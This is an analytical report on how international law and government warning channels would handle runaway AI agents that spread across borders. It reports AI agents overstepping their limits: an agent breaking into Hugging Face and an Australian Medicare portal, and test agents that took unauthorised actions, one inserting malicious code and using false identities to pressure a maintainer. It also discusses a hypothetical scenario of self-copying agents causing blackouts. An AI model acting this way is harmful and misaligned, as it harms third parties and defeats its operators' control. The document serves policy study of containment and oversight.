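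A central issue in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) was how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its acts. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua argued that it had also devised their strategy and directed their tactics. The Court held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' violations only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. It found that Nicaragua had not proved such control, but held the United States responsible for arming the contras and for mining Nicaraguan ports.

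By this test, a government that funds an AI company and buys its models is not responsible for everything the company's agents do. The victim would have to show that officials controlled the particular operation. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it to decide state responsibility.

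Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the July break-in would have caused an international crisis if the model behind it had come from a Chinese company. That is probably right politically, but the legal test would be the same. The break-in was not an act of the US government, because nobody has produced evidence that US officials controlled OpenAI's agents. The same reasoning would apply to an identical accident at a Chinese company.

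Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a case with a closer link to a government. In tests, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real people or projects. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm, so Britain may not have breached any obligation. But it could not easily deny responsibility for the agents' actions on the grounds that nobody had ordered them. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they exceed their instructions, and the same reasoning could extend to software that officials operate.

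Verfassungsblog (2024) discusses Jaemin Lee's view that it remains unsettled whether a state is responsible for the acts of its AI systems. Lee's concern is that increasingly autonomous systems may exceed human control, which would make it problematic to hold an owner responsible for acts it neither knew of nor controlled. The article itself argues that the existing rules are adequate. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* likewise treats the conduct of state organs as attributable to the state even when they use AI. Holding the state responsible seems the better view when an intelligence service releases agents and then loses control of them, because releasing them was the service's own act and a state could otherwise escape responsibility by making its weapons harder to control.

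### The duty not to let one's territory be used for harm

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm even if the harmful act was not its own. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that Britain's navy had swept and thought safe. More than 40 sailors died. Nobody could establish who had laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel case* (1949) the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible because it had known about them and given no warning.

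The Court relied on circumstantial evidence to conclude that Albania knew about the mines, because their presence in its waters did not prove this by itself. According to UNEP's summary of the case, the evidence showed that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. The judgment, as extracted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), bases Albania's duty to warn partly on the general principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of others.

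The governments in the scenario are in a similar position to Britain, since they know where the agents are running but not who released them. If they send the rival state a list of infected machines, that state can no longer claim ignorance. It could still dispute the evidence, but it would have to investigate. Sharing evidence with a suspect therefore has a legal advantage, because it can create a duty, and a breach of that duty would later justify a countermeasure.

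Lawyers call this duty "due diligence". It requires reasonable efforts, and a state that makes them has complied even if the agents escape. The standard is higher for states that can do more. In June the United States took only hours to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, so it could hardly claim to have no power over its AI companies. A country that only hosts a foreign company's servers might have less expertise, but it could probably still cut off their electricity.

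Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France and Germany have said it does, while the United States and Israel have doubted that it is an established rule there. The UN's norms for responsible behaviour online include a similar commitment, but they are voluntary. Just Security says international law "arguably" imposes the duty on states where companies develop or deploy AI agents. It adds that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

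On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on healthcare broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics, and accessed three other government systems. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. Under the reasoning in the Corfu Channel case, the US government's responsibility would depend partly on when its officials learned of the intrusion. If OpenAI had not told them, they might have had no information to pass on to Australia.

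If states were responsible only for what they knew, a government could reduce its liability by requiring its companies to report less. One way to prevent this is to also hold states responsible for what they should have known. Due diligence would then probably include compulsory incident reporting, checks on how developers contain their agents during tests, legal power to order a shutdown, and prompt warnings to foreign victims.

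The United States has only some of this. On 16 October three US agencies published practices for handling "control incidents", in which capable agents exceed the limits on their task without anyone directing them to, but Eurasia Review notes that the practices are voluntary. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a Senate bill, announced on 1 October, that would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Even the voluntary practices may have some legal effect abroad, though, because a government that has published guidance on such incidents will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen one.

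### Countermeasures

Suppose the rival state receives the list, could easily isolate the machines, and does nothing. If due diligence is binding, the rival has breached a duty to the victims, who may respond with countermeasures. These could include breaking into the infected servers to isolate them, or suspending a trade agreement until the rival acts.

Articles 49 to 53 set the limits on countermeasures. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, and may not be a punishment or involve force. It must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and it must end once the other state complies. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, but it may take urgent steps to protect its rights without waiting. Disconnecting a server fits these limits better than wiping it, because disconnection is easier to reverse.

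A government that takes countermeasures against a rival does so at its own risk. If the rival had not breached any duty, perhaps because its engineers were already doing everything they could, the government taking countermeasures has itself committed a wrongful act. Countermeasures are therefore a poor choice on the first evening of an emergency, when the government does not yet know what its rival knew or tried to do.

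A small victim state may also lack the means to reach the servers. Estonia has argued that uninjured states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France has rejected this for cyber operations. The Commission left the question open in Article 54.

### Why necessity looks suitable

Necessity excuses a breach of an obligation when the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It does not depend on the other state's conduct, so a government could rely on it to act against runaway AI agents in a country that had done nothing wrong.

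In one famous case, no government accused another of wrongdoing. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. According to the Commission's commentary, Britain offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. Governments later agreed a convention for similar cases.

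The commentary also discusses precautions against future harm, such as Russia's 1893 ban on seal hunting in an area of the high seas. Russia feared that hunters would wipe out the seals in the coming season. It presented the ban as provisional and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain. A government isolating foreign servers could similarly act for only a few days and offer to hand control to the host country as soon as possible.

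Each of the conditions in Article 25 could still defeat the plea.

- The act must be the only way. If the host could isolate the machines in time, the victim must let it do so, even if that is slower or more expensive than acting alone.
- The peril must be grave and imminent. Some uncertainty is acceptable, but the evidence available at the time must clearly establish the danger.
- The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A victim could not lawfully save its own power grid by shutting down the servers that another country's hospitals need.
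- The state must not have contributed to the danger. If an American company's agents escaped because of lax American supervision, the United States might not be able to rely on necessity to break into the foreign servers they reached.

The acting government is not the sole judge of these conditions. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a joint dam project on the Danube. The Court accepted necessity as part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea. Even a government whose plea succeeds may have to compensate for the damage.

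A state cannot use necessity to excuse unlawful force. Article 26 rules out such excuses for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, and the ban on aggression is one of these. The Commission's classic example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by saying that necessity knows no law. Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is no precedent for bombing a data centre in another state's territory, because the ship was an abandoned wreck outside any such territory.

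### Self-defence against agents that no state controls

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Customary law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate.

Only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court looked at an attack's scale and effects, and many states apply the same approach to cyber operations. The break-in at Hugging Face would fall far short of an armed attack. Blackouts that killed many people might qualify if a state had caused them, so the victims in the scenario would have a strong claim against a government that had sent the agents.

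States disagree about self-defence when the attacker is not a state. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it could strike the Islamic State group in Syria because the Syrian government was "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. Britain, Australia and Turkey have made similar arguments. Mexico and Brazil have objected at the United Nations, partly because the doctrine lets the attacked state decide for itself that another government has failed. The International Court of Justice referred in 2004 to an armed attack "by one State against another State", but the following year it avoided deciding whether an attack by irregular forces alone could trigger the right of self-defence.

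Both sides can also cite an older precedent, the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. American citizens owned the ship, which was carrying recruits and military material to insurgents in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Supporters of the modern doctrine can point out that the threat came from private persons. Opponents can answer that Webster's test was very strict and that the Charter has since banned force. The Commission also warns in its commentary that the law in 1837 had a quite different basis.

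The doctrine is even harder to apply to runaway agents, because there may be no attacker. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the Court considered whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks at the United States, which suggests that an accident might not be an armed attack. A government could reply that Article 51 does not mention intention and that its citizens are dying either way. The law is unclear here, but the argument for using force is weakest where the host is trying to help, because needing a day to find the machines does not make it unable to act.

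### Disabling servers abroad by cyber means

If the victims broke into infected servers in the rival state and disconnected them without damaging any equipment, this would probably not count as a use of force. Whether it would break any other rule depends on how one understands sovereignty.

Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule of sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. That ban covers coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, so on his view quietly isolating a few machines might be lawful without any excuse. France's defence ministry, by contrast, wrote in 2019 that unauthorised penetration of French systems could breach French sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands also treat sovereignty as a binding rule, although they do not regard every intrusion as a breach. The United States has avoided committing to either side.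 The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) finds that states' statements on cyber operations have brought their positions somewhat closer, but that gaps and friction remain.

If there is such a rule, the victims' best argument is necessity, because the operation would be narrow, temporary and a response to a danger spreading by the hour. They could also cite what governments do in practice. In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled a network of infected computers and used it to remove the malicious software from about 850,000 machines, most of them outside France, apparently without asking each country's permission.

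The Corfu Channel case is the best objection. Three weeks after mines killed British sailors in the channel, British minesweepers entered it against Albania's wishes and cut 22 mines. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths, but it rejected Britain's plea of self-help and held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. The victims could reply that agents, unlike mines, spread, so they had less time than Britain. They might also note that Britain's only penalty was the Court's declaration that it had broken the law.

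It is unclear whether the host could and would have isolated the machines in time. If so, the operation was not the only way to avert the danger, and the legal plea of necessity fails. The victims should therefore ask the host to act first and keep a record of its reply, even if they give it only a few hours.

### Bombing a data centre

A missile strike is clearly a use of force, so only the host state's consent, Security Council authorisation or self-defence could justify it. The case for a strike would be strongest if the agents had killed many people and were still attacking, if they depended on one building, and if the host state had refused to cut the building's power. Destroying the building would then end a continuing armed attack.

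The strongest objection to striking the data centre is that the host state has attacked nobody. If no state controls the agents, the legal case for a strike depends on the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine and on treating an accident as an armed attack. The strike would also have to be necessary, and a cyber operation or an attack on the building's power supply might do less harm. Under the law of armed conflict, the attackers could target the building only if it made an effective contribution to military action. A data centre running agents that a commercial company has lost control of may not meet that test. The attackers would also have to limit how much the strike harmed the building's staff and civilians elsewhere who depended on its other services.

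The legal case for using force therefore depends on whether the host's government controlled the agents. If it did, it has carried out an armed attack, and the dispute over non-state attackers no longer matters. If investigators could not tell, the government using force against the host would be acting on suspicion. The host's refusal to cut the power would strengthen that government's case among states that accept the doctrine, but would not by itself prove that the host controlled the agents.

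### A HEMP detonation

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack uses nuclear weapons, so a government's best argument that it is legal comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on those weapons. The Court found that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not say definitively whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. A president facing a rogue AI that threatened the country's existence would claim to be in that situation.

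But a global pulse attack would damage power and communications in dozens of countries that had attacked nobody, and self-defence gives no right to use force against them. Nor could the government justify the harm to civilians by pleading necessity. According to the ICRC, which promotes humanitarian law, that law allows the plea only where a particular rule provides for it. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and outer space also bans "any other nuclear explosion" there, although the United States has maintained that the treaty does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

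The government would also have to show that the pulse would disable the AI, since an attack that left the AI running could not be a necessary act of self-defence. Vermeer doubts that anyone could know this beforehand. Even if the pulse worked, countries that had attacked no one but lost their electricity would have a strong claim that the detonation was unlawful.

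## How warning and emergency systems would work

A government cannot isolate machines it does not know are infected, and by the reasoning in the Corfu Channel case it may have few duties to other countries until it knows. In the scenario, an engineer has to tell the company's managers, the company has to tell a government, and that government has to tell five others, one of them hostile. The six governments then have to agree on what is happening and respond. Binding rules cover the early steps but hardly any of the later ones.

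The rules differ by country, so suppose the two countries without power are the United States and Japan, and the data centres running the agents are in Finland and China.

### The first report

On the first morning of an emergency, only engineers at power companies and data centres know anything about it. American guidance for AI developers consists mainly of voluntary practices on "control incidents", which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October. Binding duties to report come from other rules.

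| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The European AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Operators of important services, including power, water and data centres | A national authority | 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 |
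| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| US critical infrastructure law of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours, under rules the law tells CISA to write |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | Network operators | Regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

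The European deadlines for developers start when a developer learns that its model was involved. No company in the scenario recognises the agents, so none of those deadlines has started. But operators must report the disruption whatever caused it. The Finnish data centre must send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a serious intrusion, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. It does not have to state whether an AI agent was involved, and it may not know on the first day.

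These deadlines are long for agents that copy themselves. If the agents started in one data centre and doubled the number they occupied every twelve hours, they would be in 16 after the two days that the European code allows for its most urgent reports, and in about 1,000 after the five days it allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

The definitions also leave gaps. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted under that heading, although another heading covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The European rules are written for models on the market and may not cover a model that a company has used only internally. Internal agents carried out the break-ins at both Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal.

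China's deadlines are by far the shortest. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, also lists AI as a risk, alongside dangers such as epidemics. Beijing could well learn of infected servers in China while Washington still knew only that its electricity had failed. A report written within an hour will often be wrong, but officials will at least know where to look. None of the rules in the table would require Beijing to share the report with Washington or Tokyo.

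### How Australia learned about the Medicare portal

The Medicare incident shows how long a warning can take even when nobody is hiding from an enemy. OpenAI's agent broke into the portal on 18 June, US time. It obtained information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. The agent also visited three other government sites, apparently making normal use of public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

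Documents that the Australian government later gave to parliament show how the warning progressed almost hour by hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out most of the sequence below, in Australian time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal between about 4 and 5 am |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
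| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
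| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the incident in New York |
| 10 November | The government's review of the incident |

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recognised what its agent had done. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period, because a reporting deadline has no effect until someone notices the incident. OpenAI had the incident on file for the other 29 days, and a five-day reporting limit that began on 12 August would have brought the news to Australia by 17 August.

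Australia then took nine days to pass the news from a mailbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message waited there with the rest of the mail. The agency spent the following days confirming that the weakness was real, as it should have, and rated the incident's impact "low". It told the AI Safety Institute only after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had, and remarked that "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief explained that his staff had first concentrated on checking and fixing the fault.

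The rating was a fair description of the harm but less useful as a warning, since an agent that had found its own way past a government's defences could have been doing the same elsewhere. Procedures that sort incidents by damage will tend to give the first signs of a loss of control the lowest priority.

Secrecy also affected the handling of the incident. On 18 September the minister's staff read that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas, and worried that it would announce the Australian one before they were ready. The security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without the government's consent. It is normal for an official to want this, but in an emergency, an affected country that stays quiet while it prepares its announcement leaves other countries without a warning.

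News of a blackout would have reached the prime minister in far less than nine days. But the delays at OpenAI came before anyone saw any damage, which is when isolating one data centre might still be enough.

### Warning other governments

By the end of the first day in the scenario, the Finnish authorities probably know that a data centre has a serious intrusion. If the intrusion affects other EU members, the directive requires Finland to inform them and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay. The duty does not extend to the United States, Japan or China.

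Beyond the EU, Finland could use a directory of contacts that UN members opened in May 2024. Each participating government can name a diplomat and a technical official to contact about serious cyber incidents, but joining and replying are both voluntary. Finland would more likely call its NATO allies, and technical teams in different countries often know one another. The news would probably reach the US government through these routes within hours and the Japanese government soon after, but the Chinese government might hear only an accusation.

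No treaty requires a government to warn another about runaway AI agents. The disputed duty of due diligence might, but it doesn't specify how soon to give the warning or whom to contact. The two governments that matter most agreed in September 2026 on a channel that is supposed to close this gap between them.

### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reported that about nine people from each side met for seven hours and reached no concrete agreement. The Americans explained how they evaluated and monitored AI, while the Chinese raised export controls. The US government announced new tariffs the same day. ABC News' *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others* quotes a White House statement that called the talks "candid and constructive",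 but the two sides did not schedule a second meeting.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face came two months later, so the summer's incidents did not start the process, though they may have sped it up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, held a first session in September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* attributes this to China's commerce ministry, which described the AI agreement as one of the results of trade consultations held from 20 to 23 September.

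Both governments then published the outcome of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also says the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue and channel in nearly the same way, but uses the term "AI" instead of "SI".

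The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to adopt the American term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the difference is probably harmless. But a lawyer trying to avoid an obligation could still argue that a mediocre agent that had shut down a port did not count as superintelligence.

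Both texts include a promise to establish a channel, but neither defines an incident or names a contact. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and "who sits at each end". Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, a role the American text does not mention.

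On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he confirmed the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. That would suit a repeat of the July break-in, once the developer had recognised its agents, but not the scenario, where neither government knows whose models are involved.

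Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent described a further understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of the written statements released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

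Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Shenzhen meeting therefore gave the channel political support but did not publicly settle what would trigger its use or who the contacts would be. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next session of the official dialogue for the 27th. It is unclear whether that session took place.

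Even an established channel might fail in an emergency. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed on a hotline for problems in handling cybercrime cases, as part of a dialogue that lapsed within a few years. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. A government may not answer because it wants to show anger, or because its officials have not yet decided what to say.

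Bessent and He are experienced at negotiating with each other, but neither runs the networks or the armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two militaries are preparing a separate memorandum on crisis communications. If an outage might be caused by either a runaway agent or an attack, there could be two conversations at once, with a finance official offering help while a general asks about aircraft. The governments would do better to name offices that are staffed all night than to rely on individuals, especially as Trump had just replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of outages.

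Trump also said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, since the United States was ahead. Washington could still give China a basic warning by sending a list of infected addresses and saying what it had disconnected, without revealing anything about how American models work. Explaining how the agents got in would be harder, because that might expose a weakness that Chinese intelligence could use.

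### Assessment and action on the third day

Once several governments know about the agents, they need a shared estimate of how far the agents have spread. No international body is responsible for producing one. The United States, Japan, the EU and seven other members founded a network of government AI institutes in 2024, but it works on methods of testing models, and China is not a member. The UN's scientific panel takes months to write its reports. The most likely result is two separate assessments, one by American allies, which Beijing would have little reason to trust, and one by China.

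Companies might fill part of the gap. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence within a day of realising they were investigating the same event. A cloud company with customers in all six countries would see more than most governments, but it could not give foreign intelligence services its customers' records without legal authority. Chinese and American companies might not talk to each other at all.

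Joint action then depends on powers that each government can use only within its own borders. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but this helps only if someone has identified the model. Finnish authorities would have to deal with the building in Finland. The US government used export controls in June to cut off two Anthropic models, and China's government has extensive powers over its network operators. By the 72nd hour, each of the six might be acting sensibly at home, but a coordinated, simultaneous shutdown would require a decision by leaders who might have spoken to each other only once or twice.

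### What happened in four earlier emergencies

Governments have more experience with warning systems for radiation, disease, computer worms and bank failures. They built most of these systems after an emergency showed that they lacked one.

| Emergency | What governments shared, and how late | Who could compel action | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A brief Soviet statement after about 68 hours, and a detailed account after four months | The Soviet government | A treaty on notification within five months |
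| COVID-19, 2019–20 | A Chinese reply to the World Health Organization (WHO) two days after it asked; the virus's genome publicly on 11 January | Each government at home; the WHO could only advise | Amended health regulations in 2024 and a pandemic agreement in 2025 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Technical advice within hours, a formal American accusation after seven months | Each government at home | Sanctions and better national defences, but no treaty |
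| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Emergency dollar loans between central banks after four months, without limit after 14 | Central banks, regulators and legislatures at home | Regular G20 summits, a Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks |

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it at 9 pm on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms and Swedish diplomats had asked questions. The delay used up nearly all of the 72 hours. No treaty required the Soviet Union to disclose the accident.

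The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that September, requires a government to notify "forthwith" any states that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The notice must give the accident's time, exact location and nature. Each member names a contact, and the IAEA keeps its own contact on duty at all hours. The notice is a good model for a first message about AI agents, because a government can know these facts early and report them without accepting blame.

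The convention, however, has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Measurements pointed to a source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no government declared an accident. AI agents hiding on ordinary servers leave much less for other countries to detect than a radioactive cloud does, so an AI version of the treaty would depend more on the honesty of the government where the incident began.

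The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. After learning of an unusual outbreak, a government has 48 hours to assess it and another 24 to notify the WHO if it might be an international emergency. Officials assess whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these is yes, they must notify the WHO, even if they don't know the cause.

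A similar test for AI would have caught the Medicare incident. The incident was unusual, though not serious, and an agent that had crossed one border could cross others. The test might also catch many of the roughly 11 incidents a day that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted, so it would need either a higher threshold or enough staff to sort through them.

These rules did not produce a prompt warning in 2019. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and had to ask Beijing for details. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before a team of scientists published the genome without waiting for permission. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent review panel later called February a lost month because so many governments waited to see what would happen. By April, some 80 countries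 and territories had restricted exports of masks and other medical goods.

China and other governments delayed for different reasons. Chinese local officials had incentives to withhold bad news from their superiors, and China's one-hour rule for reporting cyber incidents could run into the same problem. Other governments had the warning and still didn't act promptly, which no reporting rule can prevent. Scientists did much better, and vaccine developers started work within days of seeing the genome. An equivalent for AI would be to publish the agents' code and behaviour as soon as anyone captures a copy.

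**WannaCry**, a worm that encrypted computers for ransom, began to spread through a flaw in Windows on 12 May 2017. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. It used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, stopped most of the spread that afternoon. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and when he registered it, new copies shut themselves down. He did not need to know who had written the worm, which the United States formally blamed on North Korea in December. Of the four cases, this outbreak is the closest to the scenario, and it supports those who want to start containment without first knowing who is responsible. But stopping it also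 took a lot of luck, because the worm's creators had left in an off switch and no AI was looking for ways around him.

Despite the warning, some companies had still not patched all their machines six weeks later, when another piece of malware, NotPetya, crippled them using the same flaw, among other methods.

In August 2007, at the start of the financial crisis, European banks began to run short of dollars, which their own central banks could not print. That December the US Federal Reserve started lending dollars to the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank, which lent them to banks. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Fed expanded these loans to more countries, and by mid-October it had removed the limits on lending to four central banks. Six central banks also cut interest rates together on 8 October.

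Central bankers could move this quickly because few of them had to agree, they had met regularly for years, and each had legal authority to act the same day. Helping foreign banks also protected American markets, so the Federal Reserve did not have to act out of generosity.

Cooperation was worse where a government had to accept losses for others. On the weekend Lehman failed, British authorities declined to waive a shareholder vote that was blocking a rescue by Barclays. Two weeks later Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts without consulting its partners, and savers moved money out of Britain to take advantage of the guarantee. A shutdown of data centres would resemble the British and Irish cases more than the dollar loans, because each government would have to give something up.

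### Whether a crisis produces cooperation

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House argue that an AI crisis could make agreement possible among governments that now resist it, provided that institutions and draft texts are ready. The nuclear convention is good evidence for this. The IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, but they attracted little interest until the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Diplomats then worked from them and finished a treaty in months instead of years. It also helped that the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to repair its reputation, a motive that did not depend on having a draft ready.

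The financial crisis supports a second version of the claim, about cooperation during an emergency. A draft treaty is of little use then, because governments can use only what they already have. The central banks already had staff, powers and habits of working together.

COVID-19 is the hardest case for Chatham House's argument. Governments had rewritten the international health regulations after SARS, an earlier epidemic, and by 2020 the WHO had binding rules, contacts available around the clock and an emergency committee. Governments still cooperated poorly from the first week, and cooperation got worse as Washington and Beijing blamed each other for the pandemic. Real reforms followed, but governments left the sharing of virus samples and vaccines to a later annex of the pandemic agreement, and the United States withdrew from the WHO in January 2026.

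Negotiations over cyberattacks are another counterexample. In June 2017, between the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, a UN group of experts from 25 governments failed to agree on how international law applies online, partly because of disputes over countermeasures and self-defence. It failed even though the governments had all just seen in WannaCry what a self-spreading program could do, the group was already in session, and earlier groups had left it agreed texts to build on.

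The WHO could not enter a country without permission, and the UN group had no operational role, so a defender of the claim could argue that these institutions were not ready. But the claim becomes impossible to test if every failure counts as proof of poor preparation. Defining readiness beforehand is more useful. Judging by the central banks, it means contacts who know one another, a trigger that both sides have written down, and legal power to act without a new law. Governments also have to want roughly the same thing. Four emergencies are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and because they are all famous, they leave out crises that good preparation kept small.

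By that standard, the US–China channel was not ready in November 2026. The two countries' leaders had met, but the public record showed no trigger and no duty officer, and American law still relied on voluntary practices for much of the information Washington would need. If an emergency began under those conditions, Chernobyl suggests that a good treaty might follow within the year. But the first 72 hours would probably go much as they did in 1986, with a foreign engineer discovering the problem before the responsible government disclosed it.

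Some of this is easy to improve. The IAEA regularly tests its notification system with exercises in which governments respond to an invented accident. The United States and China could do the same without sharing any information about their models. One side would send a message at three in the morning about a fictitious incident, and both would learn how long it took someone with authority to answer.
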